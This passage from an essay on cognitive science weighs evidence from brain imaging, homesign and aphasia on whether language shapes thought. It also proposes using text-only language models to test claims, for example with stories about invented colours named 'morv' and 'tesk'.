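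They offer two reasons why it might. The first is that words are compact, so someone who has the word "nine" can keep track of exactly nine sheep without picturing each one. The second is that words are the product of many minds over many generations. Very few of us could invent a number system, but any child who grows up with number words can learn one. A child who learns a vocabulary therefore acquires thousands of distinctions that other people have already found useful.

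We can't infer from a machine's success in learning from language alone how much a child depends on language, because the child also has eyes, hands and other people to watch. Lupyan and colleagues recognise that even the claim about machines needs a comparison between a network that learns from language and a similar one that learns from everything else. They predict that the second network would show the kinds of intelligence that other animals have but would struggle with analogies and with understanding what others believe.

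Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, defend nearly the opposite view with evidence from the brain. Researchers locate a person's language areas by scanning the person's brain while they read sentences and while they read something similar but meaningless, such as a string of invented words. The areas that respond more to sentences form a network, mostly on the left side of the brain, that responds to spoken, written and signed language.

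Researchers can then test whether the language areas also respond when the person does something else. These areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic puzzles and other difficult problems, which engage a separate set of areas. Thinking about what another person believes engages a third set. If people reasoned in words, the language areas should be active in all these tasks.

Even reasoning about what people have just read may happen largely outside the language network. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, participants read pairs of sentences, some of which implied what had caused an illness. The language network responded more strongly to pairs with no causal connection, perhaps because they were harder to make sense of. The paper concludes that the language system probably doesn't make such inferences but passes information to areas that deal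 with meaning.

Lupyan and colleagues accept that the networks are separate but deny that this makes thought independent of language. They point out that language models develop specialised circuits too. The parts that make a verb agree with its subject may well differ from the parts that diagnose a disease. That separation would not show that the model could diagnose diseases without having learned from language, since it learned nearly everything it knows that way.

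The analogy is good, and it narrows the dispute. Separate brain areas in an adult show which parts are working at that moment, but not what the adult needed in childhood to build them. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their strongest claim to mature brains and describe the evidence on language's role in development as "complex and controversial". They also call language a powerful means of passing on knowledge. So both sides can agree that a blind child learns from other people's words that strawberries are red, though they disagree about whether words also change what the child can think.

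The philosopher Guy Dove takes an intermediate position. He told The New York Times (2024) that thought doesn't need language but that language can enhance it, for instance when we think about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it. Some experiments support this. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name, and have more trouble learning rules or attending to one feature of an object when another task interferes with their use of language. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that it isn't always clear that such effects come from the language network.

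### Deafness and aphasia

The best human evidence about development comes from deaf people who grew up without a conventional sign language. Most had hearing parents who didn't sign, and many invented gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families. They could see and touch the world as well as anyone, so in that respect they are the reverse of a text-only model.

Lupyan and colleagues cite three findings about people who grew up without language input. Adult homesigners had trouble understanding that another person can hold a false belief, although they had spent their lives watching people interact. Children without language input did worse than others on some spatial reasoning tasks. Homesigners also had difficulty representing exact numbers, even though they lived in a society that uses numbers every day.

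These results are hard to explain if language only expresses finished thoughts. But they don't completely isolate the effect of language, because a child who shares no language with the family also misses explanations, gossip, stories and much of school. The most informative comparison is with deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth, who also can't hear but have a full language. If only the children without a language have difficulty, deafness itself isn't the cause. It would still be unclear whether they lacked the words and grammar or the information that conversation provides. For understanding other people's beliefs, Lupyan and colleagues suggest it is the information, since we mostly find out what others are thinking when they tell us.

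Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, lets researchers test which abilities still depend on language in adulthood. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people who could hardly understand or produce sentences but could do mathematics, reason logically, work out causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believed. One such person is enough to show that an adult can do these things with very little language. This is an existence proof, like one from a text-only model, and it has a similar limit. The person had decades of language before the brain damage, so the case can't show that anyone could develop these abilities without language.

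Lupyan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which other people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. The second finding is more relevant to concepts because it suggests that words help people pick out one feature and ignore the rest.

These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. A stroke large enough to destroy language often damages neighbouring areas as well, and that damage might explain the poor reasoning. A patient could also fail a test because they didn't understand the instructions. *Under pressure*, a study of people with aphasia after a stroke, used a standard reasoning test made of patterns and pointed out that the examiner gives the instructions aloud.

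But a test without words may still draw on language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, makes this point about a task in which people arrange pictures to tell a story. Psychologists usually class the task as perceptual, but the person has to understand and construct a story, and may do so partly in language.

The clearest contrast is in understanding false beliefs, which homesigners struggle to do, while people who lose language as adults show no pronounced difficulty. This suggests that language helps people develop the ability but that they can later use it without much language. The same might be true of some concepts. A blind adult could have learned about colour entirely through conversation and now think about it with few or no words. A brain scan showing little activity in the language network would then not reveal where the knowledge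 came from.

### Three uses that survive

These objections don't apply to the simplest use of a text-only model, which is to refute a claim that something cannot be learned from text. The claim has to be specific enough for a model's performance to contradict it. Glenberg and Robertson's claim about affordances was specific enough, and GPT-3's partial success counts against it. The claim that text can't give real understanding is too vague, because its defenders can always say that the model's success wasn't real understanding.

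The second use is to estimate what a particular body of text contains. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, use a model as a stand-in for a theory that assumes little built-in knowledge of language, and ask whether the model can learn a given pattern from a given text. Suzuki and Sugawara report mixed results. Many of Ziv and colleagues' models did badly on some complicated English constructions, while another researcher got better results with post-trained models.

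Such an estimate is a minimum, because a better learner might find more in the same text. It is most useful when researchers can change the text or the learner. *A promise of LLMs* recommends building a chosen constraint into a model's design or training and observing its effect. Researchers can now do this with no more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. To study concepts, a researcher could compare what a model learns about smell from cookery books, novels and conversation, and so find out which would be most worth giving to someone who can't smell.

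The third use is to generate predictions and test them on people. The word vectors trained on novels seemed to link colours with temperatures indirectly. If people do the same, they should come to associate a colour with a temperature without ever reading about the two together, and the association should grow stronger as more things connect them.

To test this, a researcher could invent a planet with two colours that nobody on Earth has seen, "morv" and "tesk". Participants read short stories about 24 invented things, 12 of each colour. Some stories give a thing's colour and others show whether it is hot or cold, but none does both. Of the 12 morv things, 9 are cold in one version of the stories, 6 in a second and 3 in a third. The corresponding numbers for the tesk things are 3, 6 and 9, so every version has 12 cold things and 12 hot ones and uses each word equally often.

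The researcher first gives each version to a base model, followed by "The morv drink was", and calculates

ln[*p*("cold") / *p*("hot")].

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.04 after the first version, 0.08 and 0.08 after the second, and 0.04 and 0.12 after the third. The scores are then about 1.1, 0 and −1.1. These scores predict that people who read the first version will rate morv coldest and people who read the third will rate it warmest. Blind and sighted people should show the same pattern, because neither group has ever seen morv.

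If participants' ratings follow the model's order, people can pick up such associations from indirect evidence. If a memory test shows that participants remember the stories, but their ratings don't differ between versions, then the model learned an association from the text that people didn't. If only participants who can list the cold morv things show the effect, they are probably reasoning from remembered examples instead of gradually absorbing a pattern. Each result would be a valid finding about people even if the model turned out to work quite differently.

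An afternoon of stories about morv could show that people can learn in this way, but not that this is how they came to think of blue as cold. To show that, researchers would have to follow blind and sighted children over several years, recording what they hear and read about blue things and when they start to call the colour cold.
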